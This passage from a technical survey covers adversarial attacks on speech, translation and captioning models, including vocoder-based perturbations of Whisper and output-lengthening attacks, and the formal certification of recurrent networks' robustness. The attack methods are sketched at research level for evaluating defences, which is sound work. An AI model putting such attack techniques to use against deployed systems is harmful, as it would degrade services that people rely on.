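If the test had stopped at the second row, the defence would have looked useful, although it raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 10.9% to 17.0%. Once the attack calculated gradients through the vocoder, the transcript contained almost none of the speaker's words. The attacker's phrase still did not appear, and Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder can be a useful countermeasure. Their conclusion is reasonable for the attack they ran, but that attack took at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second, while Carlini and Wagner used 5,000. The remaining protection may therefore only reflect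 a short search.

Their best result has even less support. With the same defences, a Transformer recognizer had a word error rate of 15.8% under the masked attack. The researchers did not try an attack through the vocoder on this model, because it would have taken too much computing time.

Most defences for speech assume that the attacker adds noise to the waveform. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead convert a recording into features with WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, make small changes to those features, and use a vocoder to turn the result back into speech. They choose the changes using the gradients of the ordinary Whisper-small, then test the recordings on versions of the model with various defences.

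One version with adversarial training had a word error rate of 5.7% without an attack, 6% to 30% under five earlier attacks, and 71% under the new one. Without the part of the attack's objective that rewards errors, the rate was only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone does not explain the increase. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5% and judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

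The new attack does not refute the claim that the model withstands a stated amount of added noise, because it does not keep to that limit. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that an attack outside a defence's threat model can be useful research but does not break the defence. The new attack does show that the threat model left out changes that people hardly notice.

The 6% to 30% figures are also weak evidence of robustness to added noise. Liao and colleagues computed the earlier attacks on the undefended Whisper-small too, so those attacks tested transfer to the defended model. An attacker with the defended model's gradients might do much more damage with added noise alone.

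### How much a failed attack is worth

A failed attack can still be good evidence, depending on how likely the attack was to find a failure. Suppose a tester believes there is a 90% chance that a model has a failure within the budget on a certain input. Let q be the probability that the attack finds a failure if there is one. If the attack finds nothing, the chance that a failure exists becomes

0.9 × (1 − q) / [0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1].

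| q | Chance of a failure after the attack finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

A failed attack barely changes the tester's opinion if the attack was weak, but nearly reverses it if the attack was very strong. Running a second attack helps if it tends to find failures the first one misses. Two independent attacks, each with q = 0.9, have a combined q of 0.99, but two nearly identical attacks are little better than one.

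A tester can estimate q by running the attack where failures are known to exist. He and Glass did something similar with replies they knew their dialogue models could produce. The estimate may not hold for a new defence, which may hide the kind of failure the search is good at finding.

Evidence of robustness can build up, as it did for adversarially trained image models. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness figure for one such model. Uesato and colleagues did not expect such a model to mask its gradients, but training could still have taught it to do so, so they attacked it with SPSA. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it is much better evidence than a single failed attack, because SPSA needs no gradients and had just broken two other defences.

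Strong attacks can also show how much effort or distortion an attacker needs to beat a defence. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that blocking most attacks is valuable if the attacker wants to deliver a particular piece of malware and has to rebuild it after each failure. They acknowledge that it is less valuable if the attacker has many programs and needs only one to get through. Defences that take a lot of computation are also harder to test. PixelDefend is slow to run, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a search using more computation might find still more failures.

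Successful attacks also help developers, since each one gives them a specific fault to fix. If a capable attacker tries to make a system fail and cannot, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence that chance disturbances will not make it fail either. Failed attacks are far stronger evidence of this than the same number of random tests.

### Testing the attack as well as the model

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to begin with a precise threat model, so that others can prove the claim wrong, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Once researchers have built a defence, they should try as hard as they can to break it. The attack should cover the whole system, including any step that cleans the input, and should have a loss that suits the defence. Many of the other recommendations are checks on the attack itself:

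| Check | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | If more attacks succeed, the search had stopped too early |
| Allow a much larger change | If some attacks still fail when any change is allowed, the attack is faulty |
| Compare one step with many | If one step does better, the longer search is going wrong |
| Run an attack without gradients, and one that sees only the final label | If either succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading |
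| Try at least 10,000 random changes per input | If they find failures that the attack missed, the attack needs work |
| Fix the random choices in a random defence | If the attack still fails, randomness is not the reason |
| Run a new attack on a model known to be fragile | If it fails there too, its failure elsewhere means little |

The checks need some adjustment for sequence models. For text, "any change" should include replacing the whole sentence with one that has a different correct label. For translation, the tester must first define what counts as a wrong output, because a larger budget will also produce more translations that are changed but still correct.

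Software can do some of this checking. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six measures that automatically detect problems in an attack's search, along with a procedure for fixing them. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas and found two previously undescribed kinds of failure that affected many popular attack programs. But Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the dummy classes illustrate why. A search can work perfectly but have the wrong goal, and someone has to study the defence to notice this.

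Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet all the recommendations. They ask researchers to publish their code and trained models so others can repeat the attacks and try new ones. They estimated that, at the time, only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They also recommend proving a lower bound on robustness for models where this is possible.

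## Formal proofs of robustness set beside attacks

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) tried to make models produce outputs that were far too long. Their attack worked on a translation model, where one three-token input produced a 575-token output, but it almost never worked on an image captioner called Show-and-Tell. To find out whether the captioner was robust or the attack was too weak, they built a tool that searches for a proof of robustness.

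### An attack on output length

An output ends when the end-of-sequence token has the highest score. An attacker who prevents this can waste the computing time of a company that offers the model as a service, or disrupt a program that expects a short answer. Wang and colleagues wrote the requirement as

for every x′ in S, length(x′) ≤ K,

where S contains every input the attacker may make from x, and length(x′) is the number of tokens the model produces for x′ under greedy decoding. Checking this requirement takes no human judgement, which makes it much easier to test than the quality of a translation.

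Length changes in whole tokens, so it has no useful gradient. The attack therefore minimises a stand-in. If the current output has k tokens, the stand-in is

```
J = Σ over t = 1…k of  max{ z(t, end) − max over w ≠ end of z(t, w),  −ε }
```

where z(t, w) is the logit of token w at position t. Once the end token trails an ordinary word at all k positions, the output has to continue beyond k. The floor of −ε does the same job as in Seq2Sick.

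For text, the attack assigns a score to every vocabulary token at each position it may change, adjusts the scores by gradient descent, and then samples real tokens from them. Wang and colleagues tested it on a German-English LSTM translator with attention, using 100 sentences whose normal translations had at most 75 tokens. For comparison, they tried 10,000 random versions of each sentence.

When the attacker could replace every token, 10% of the gradient attacks produced more than 100 tokens, compared with three of the million random versions. Wang and colleagues describe their attack as 1,000 times more effective than random search, but they count every random version separately. Per sentence, random search succeeded on at most three of the 100 and the gradient attack on about ten. Random search also turned a six-token sentence into 312 tokens, which is more than the 50-fold lengthening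 reported in the paper's summary.

The long outputs often end in a loop. In one example, the translation of a sentence about handing a weapon through a fence became "names" repeated dozens of times. Because these attacks could replace the whole sentence, they show that harmful inputs exist but give little evidence about the effect of small changes. The gradient attack succeeded less often when it could change only 30% or 50% of the tokens. When it could set the embeddings to any values, the output always exceeded 500 tokens, so the main obstacle was having to use real tokens.

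Show-and-Tell was much harder to attack. Wang and colleagues let each pixel of 500 photographs change by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only one caption, at 25 words, exceeded the training data's maximum of 20. They attribute this to the captioner's strong bias towards captions of normal length and to saturated gates in its LSTM decoder. But saturated gates can also cause gradient masking, which is a reason to doubt the attack.

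### Greedy decoding as an integer program

The proof method turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver divides the possibilities into cases and rules them out until it has found the best solution or proved that none exists. Most of a network's calculations are linear already. The exception is the ReLU activation, x = max(v, 0). If v always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, a switch d that is either 0 or 1 can represent the ReLU exactly:

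```
x ≥ 0        x ≥ v
x ≤ u·d      x ≤ v − l·(1 − d)
```

If d = 1, these conditions force x to equal v, and if d = 0, they force it to equal 0.

Wang and colleagues' new step was to represent greedy decoding in the same way. Each token w gets a switch d(w), and exactly one switch must be 1. With m for the highest logit, the conditions are

```
m ≥ z(w)                          for every token w
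m ≤ z(w) + C(w)·(1 − d(w))        for every token w
```

The constant C(w) is large enough that the second condition has no effect when d(w) = 0. When d(w) = 1, the two conditions together make the logit of w the highest. The decoder's next input is then the sum over all tokens w of d(w) times the embedding of w, which is also linear, so the program can cover the whole chain from the pixels to the last token.

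The solver looks for the altered image that maximises

min over t = 1…K of [ highest ordinary logit at step t − logit of the end token at step t ].

If the maximum is positive, the solver has found an image for which the output continues beyond K steps. If it is negative, the end token has the highest score at one of the first K steps for every image within the budget.

Wang and colleagues ran this only on a very small captioner, which lists the digits in images of one to three handwritten digits side by side. Its recurrent part has 32 hidden units with ReLU activations. On 100 images, neither random search nor a gradient attack of 10,000 steps could lengthen an output when each pixel could change by at most 0.01. For small limits on the pixel change, the solver proved that no such attack exists. The attacks began to succeed at larger limits, and at 0.25 the model output "3, 3, 5, 3" for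 an image of a single 3. Between these extremes, the solver could not decide many images within the 30 minutes allowed for each.

So the attack's failures at small budgets were not due to a weak search, at least on this captioner. The question remains open for Show-and-Tell, because Wang and colleagues did not run the proof on it. Show-and-Tell's LSTM uses sigmoid and tanh functions, which this encoding cannot represent exactly, and the program would need a switch for every word in the vocabulary at every output step. The proof also covers only the length of a caption, so a list with the right number of digits would meet the requirement even if the digits were wrong.

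### Lines around tanh and planes around gates

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, can handle tanh and LSTM gates because it encloses each curved function between two straight lines instead of calculating the outputs exactly. It then uses the lines to bound how far the final scores can move.

If the input v to a tanh is between 0 and 1, tanh(v) lies between the lines 0.76v and 0.76v + 0.08. If v can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the closest pair of parallel lines that bounds the curve is 0.28 apart. Doubling the range more than triples the gap because a longer piece of the curve is less like a straight line.

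To bound a score, POPQORN starts at the output and replaces one step after another with its lines. Take the two-step network

h(1) = tanh(x(1)),  h(2) = tanh(h(1) + x(2)),

with both inputs between 0 and 0.5. The input to the second tanh stays below 1, so

h(2) ≤ 0.76 (h(1) + x(2)) + 0.08.

The same upper line applies to h(1). Substituting it gives

h(2) ≤ 0.58 x(1) + 0.76 x(2) + 0.14.

The right-hand side is linear and reaches its maximum of about 0.81 when both inputs are 0.5. The true maximum is about 0.75. The small excess comes from the gaps between the curve and the lines, and the error from the first step carries through the second to the output.

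To compute an upper bound on the output, the method uses a function's upper line if the weight multiplying it is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. In an LSTM, each product of a gate and another quantity depends on two variables, so Ko and colleagues enclose its curved surface between two planes of the form αv + βz + γ, using gradient descent to find good ones. The rest of the calculation is the same.

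The result is a lower and an upper limit for every label's score. If the correct label's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, no change within the tested radius can alter the classification. A binary search then looks for the largest radius that passes. If 0.02 passes and 0.04 fails, it tries 0.03. A failure at 0.04 does not show that an adversarial example exists within that radius, because the limits may be too loose.

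### Certificates and attacks on the same networks

Ko and colleagues compared POPQORN with a gradient attack on networks that read images of handwritten digits one piece per step. The table also includes CLEVER, the uncertified estimate based on sampled gradients. The sizes are averages of the largest change to any pixel.

| Network | Certified radius | CLEVER | Attack distortion | Attack divided by certificate |
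|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, 4 steps, 32 units | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Simple recurrent, 14 steps, 32 units | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| Simple recurrent, 14 steps, 64 units | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 38 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM, 14 steps, 32 units | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |

For the first network, the smallest change that causes an error is therefore somewhere between 0.019 and 0.256 on average.

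The range widens with the number of steps mainly because the proof gets looser. Each step adds error, which widens the interval of values that the next step has to allow for. A wider interval puts the bounding lines further apart, so the errors compound. The attack distortion also rises slightly. The longer networks may be a little harder to fool, or the attack may search less well through a longer chain of derivatives, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

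CLEVER comes much closer to the attack's result than the certificate does, but it is sometimes too high. Ko and colleagues tested a 14-step network with 64 units, measuring the total change to all the pixels in a step (the ℓ1 norm). The certified radius was 0.16, the average CLEVER score was 2.60, and the attack succeeded with an average change of 2.11. CLEVER must therefore have exceeded the smallest successful change for some images. The same thing happened on several other networks.

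Computing certificates also took a lot of computation. With 16 graphics cards, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to compute them for 1,000 inputs to the four-step LSTMs, and a day for the 14-step ones.

### Which pen strokes matter most

POPQORN can also hold every step of an input fixed except one and compute a distance within which moving that step cannot change the model's prediction. Ko and colleagues did this for an LSTM that recognises digits from pen movements. Each step gives the pen's displacement from its previous position, so changing one step shifts everything drawn afterwards.

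For a handwritten 1, the starting point had a relatively large certified radius, and later points generally had larger radii than earlier ones. For a 4, the radius was small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second. Ko and colleagues explain that these points strongly affect the digit's shape, while points near the end of the drawing have little effect on it.

The proof method could produce part of this pattern. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that certified radii also grew towards the end when an LSTM read images of digits in seven pieces. They attribute this to approximation errors, because an error at the first piece passes through six more steps, while one at the last affects only the output layer. A small certified radius at an early step may therefore reflect a sensitive network or a loose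 proof. The large radius at the start of the 1 is better evidence about the network, because a loose proof would have made it small.

Ko and colleagues applied the same analysis to the words in questions. "Name" was among the three words with the smallest radii in a question about an entity, and "mountain" was among the three in a question about a location. These radii measure how far a word's embedding can move, so they do not show which other words could safely replace it.

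### Tighter planes and spoken words

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, finds better planes in less time. For each product in an LSTM, it samples 100 points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to fit a plane as close to them as possible while staying below them all. The plane might still rise above the surface between the points, so Prover calculates the largest overshoot exactly, from the few places where it can occur, and lowers the plane by that amount.

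The plane closest to one surface is not always the best for the proof as a whole. Prover therefore fits five planes, each to points from a different part of the range, and blends them, using gradient descent to raise the correct label's guaranteed lead. In Ryou and colleagues' worked example with a single LSTM cell, the closest planes guaranteed a lead of at least −0.11, which was too low to prove robustness. The blended planes guaranteed a lead of at least 0.01, which proved that the cell was robust and that the first attempt had failed only because its planes were too loose.

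On ten images of digits, both versions of Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN did. The first of the seven pieces took the longest to certify. For that piece, the version without blending took 65 seconds per image, the version with blending took 348, and POPQORN took 2,160. Prover still certified fewer images when the LSTM read more pieces. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, Prover certified 91% of images for an LSTM that read four pieces and 63% for one that read seven.

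Prover also certified LSTMs that classify single spoken words. The proof has to cover the conversion from sound to frequencies, which squares some values and takes logarithms of others. Ryou and colleagues bounded the squares and logarithms with lines too. When they used only the highest and lowest value of each instead, the share of spoken digits that the version without blending could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. For a classifier of 35 words, the version with blending certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

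The certificates limit the noise's peak relative to the recording's peak, the same measure Carlini and Wagner used. In a 16-bit recording that uses the full range, −90 dB is about one level, the smallest change the file can store. At −100 dB the limit is a third of a level. The certificates for the 35-word classifier therefore rule out very little that an attacker could do to an ordinary sound file. Those at −70 dB allow about ten levels, but this is still only about one-ninetieth of the average peak of the noise in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on whole sentences.

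### When every word may change

Some certificates for text cover a change to only one word. A classifier can withstand every such change and still fail when two words change together. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the attacker shift the embeddings of all the words at once. Its verifier encloses the possible hidden states in two different shapes and keeps only the overlap. On one LSTM that classified film reviews, this raised the share of reviews certified from 6.80% to 14.81% in the same computing time, although the network had not changed.

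Zhang and colleagues also used the verifier during training, by adding a loss for the worst output it could not rule out. An LSTM with 32 hidden units trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 65.29% on film reviews when each number in an embedding could change by up to 0.03. Two earlier methods of certified training reached 0.97% and 0.69%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods prepare a network for changes to only one word at a time. One of the two was their own adaptation of POPQORN. POPQORN itself can handle changes at every step, as Ko and colleagues' results on images show.

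Training with RNN-Guard reduced the LSTM's ordinary accuracy only from 75.24% to 73.94%, but one pass through the training data took almost an hour instead of nine seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the networks, first with projected gradient descent and then with an automatic tool that tries many combinations of attack methods and losses. The table shows the share of film reviews that each network classified correctly with a certificate of robustness, and the share it classified correctly under attack.

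| Network and training | Certified | Gradient attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, adversarial training | 0.65% | 62.14% | 46.89% |
| LSTM, RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 67.61% | 56.80% |
| Simple recurrent, adversarial training | 49.82% | 67.00% | 29.54% |
| Simple recurrent, RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 65.68% | 61.37% |

A low certified accuracy is weak evidence about a model's robustness. In the first row, the LSTM may be robust on anywhere from 0.65% to 46.89% of the reviews, depending on how much of the gap comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack.

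In the other three rows, accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy, which should be impossible. The adaptive attack left the third network with 29.54% accuracy, although the verifier had certified 49.82%. If both tests used the same reviews and the same budget, the attack must have succeeded on reviews that the verifier had proved safe, amounting to at least a fifth of all the reviews. The verifier may contain an error, the attack may have exceeded its budget, or the tests may have differed in some other way. Zhang and colleagues take the adaptive results as further support for RNN-Guard and do not address the conflict. Until someone resolves it, neither set of figures is reliable as a bound.

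### Dividing a failed proof into cases

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (June 2026) try to complete proofs that fail because the linear bounds are too loose. A ReLU is hard to bound tightly when its input may be positive or negative, because the function bends at zero. Their method handles the two cases separately. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the error at that unit disappears, and the method recalculates the bounds for all later steps.

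In the illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18, but a rival's score may be as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. After the split, the correct label scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other. The correct label scores higher in both cases, which completes the proof. For tanh and sigmoid, the method splits at the point that leaves the smallest area between the lines.

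Splitting n units can create 2^n cases, so the method ranks the units by their influence on the correct label's score and considers only the top five. Lin and Hong increased the budget in small increments until the ordinary proof failed, then checked whether splitting could complete it at that budget. On small colour photographs, splitting completed 35 of 50 failed proofs for a 16-unit tanh network that read each image in eight steps, and 16 of 50 when the network used 32 steps. On pen strokes read in 45 steps, it completed one of 50 for a 128-unit tanh network.

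A rescued proof may extend the certified radius by only 0.001, the size of each increase. The LSTMs in the study were also tiny, with at most 32 units and seven steps. Lin and Hong call their method "sound but incomplete", meaning that its proofs are always valid but it may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

### Limits on a network's sensitivity

Another kind of proof bounds the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change with its input, which CLEVER only estimates. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, bound this constant for simple recurrent networks. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so tanh never enlarges a difference in a unit's input. They write this condition for every unit at every step and use semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation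 over matrices, to find the smallest upper bound that the combined conditions guarantee.

They tested the method on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For one-step sequences, the certified limit was less than 1% above the highest rate a gradient search found. For long sequences, of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. If a label leads by 2 points and the true rate is 40, a limit 30% too high reduces the certified radius from 2/40 = 0.05 to about 0.038. This loss is much smaller than in the comparison on handwritten digits.

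However, these networks were easier to bound because Hamelbeck and Schiffer had trained them so that the influence of earlier states fades, and because the task was to predict water levels, not to classify text or speech. The bound might be much looser for an LSTM that has to remember a word for fifty steps.

They also tried ten million random pairs of inputs. The highest rate among these pairs was well below what the gradient search found, and the difference grew with sequence length. CLEVER also relies on samples, so it could underestimate the maximum rate in the same way.

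### A vote over noisy recordings

The proofs so far have to follow every calculation inside the network, which limits them to small models. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's answers. For a speech classifier, the method makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, and answers with the label that wins the most votes. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half, the vote's outcome stays the same for any change to the recording with an ℓ2 norm below

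r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that adding a small fixed change to the recording only shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so the shifted distribution still overlaps heavily with the original one.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, because that would take infinitely many noisy copies. If 930 of 1,000 copies get the label "stop", then p is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. If σ is 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, the certified radius is 0.01 × 1.28 = 0.0128. There is a chance of up to one in 1,000 that the estimate of p was too high and the certificate is wrong. Using more copies can reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

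The radius is also small for audio. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.0128, spread evenly over the 16,000 samples in one second, moves each sample by only 0.0001. The certificate requires the classifier to withstand random noise about 100 times as strong, and that noise may reduce its ordinary accuracy.

Whole transcripts are harder to certify by voting than single words. Noise can produce many slightly different transcripts of the same sentence, and if none of them has a probability above one half, this formula gives no certificate. Voting on each word separately requires a rule for lining up transcripts of different lengths, and the certificate must cover that rule too. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to a single run of the recognizer on a recording.

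### Certifying a sequence of letters

Most certificates for recurrent networks concern a single label, but *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) extends certification to models that read text in photographs, such as number plates. The predicted text must stay exactly the same for every permitted change to the pixels. The paper covers three designs. Two include an LSTM, one with a CTC decoder and the other with an attention decoder, and the third is a Transformer.

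With the attention decoder and the Transformer, the output text stays the same only if every character before the end token stays the same. A CTC decoder can produce the same text from different tokens because it merges repeated tokens and deletes blanks. Suppose five frames give "f f l y y", which reduces to "fly". If an attacker changes the second frame to a blank, the text is still "fly", but changing the third frame instead gives "fy". Shao and colleagues therefore work out which tokens could score highest in each frame and check that every combination reduces to the same text.

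This works because a number plate has one correct reading. Under the same requirement, a translator would fail for using a harmless synonym in its output and pass when it ignored a change of meaning in the source.

### Changes and failures outside the proof

For text, the main difficulty is that these certificates cover a continuous region around an embedding, while changes to text replace whole words. The certificates by Zhang and colleagues limit the change in each number of an embedding to 0.03, which may not reach the embedding of even one synonym. If so, the only text the certificate covers is the original. Enlarging the region to contain all the synonyms also brings in many points that no text can produce, and it loosens the linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues describe discrete word replacements as an unsolved problem for their method.

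Even testing every combination from a list of synonyms would not cover paraphrases, which can also change the order and number of words. Nobody has a complete list of the sentences that mean the same as a given one.

Network size also limits formal proofs. Zhang and colleagues consider it extremely hard to extend existing certificates to models such as BERT, whose basic version has 110 million parameters. The networks in these studies mostly have between 4 and 256 hidden units per layer. A proof about a small network does not carry over to a larger one trained for the same task, because a certificate applies only to the exact weights and inputs the verifier checked.

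The requirement being proved can also be wrong or incomplete. A certificate that a speech model is robust to added noise does not cover echoes, a different speaking rate, or an attacker who rebuilds the recording with a vocoder.

Finally, the verifier is a program and can have faults. Even when its formulas are correct, rounding can make its answer wrong. Ryou and colleagues had to allow for this in their speech proof, where a rounding error could have produced the logarithm of a negative number. Attacks are a useful check, because if one finds an adversarial example inside a certified region, the proof, the program or the statement of the budget must be wrong.
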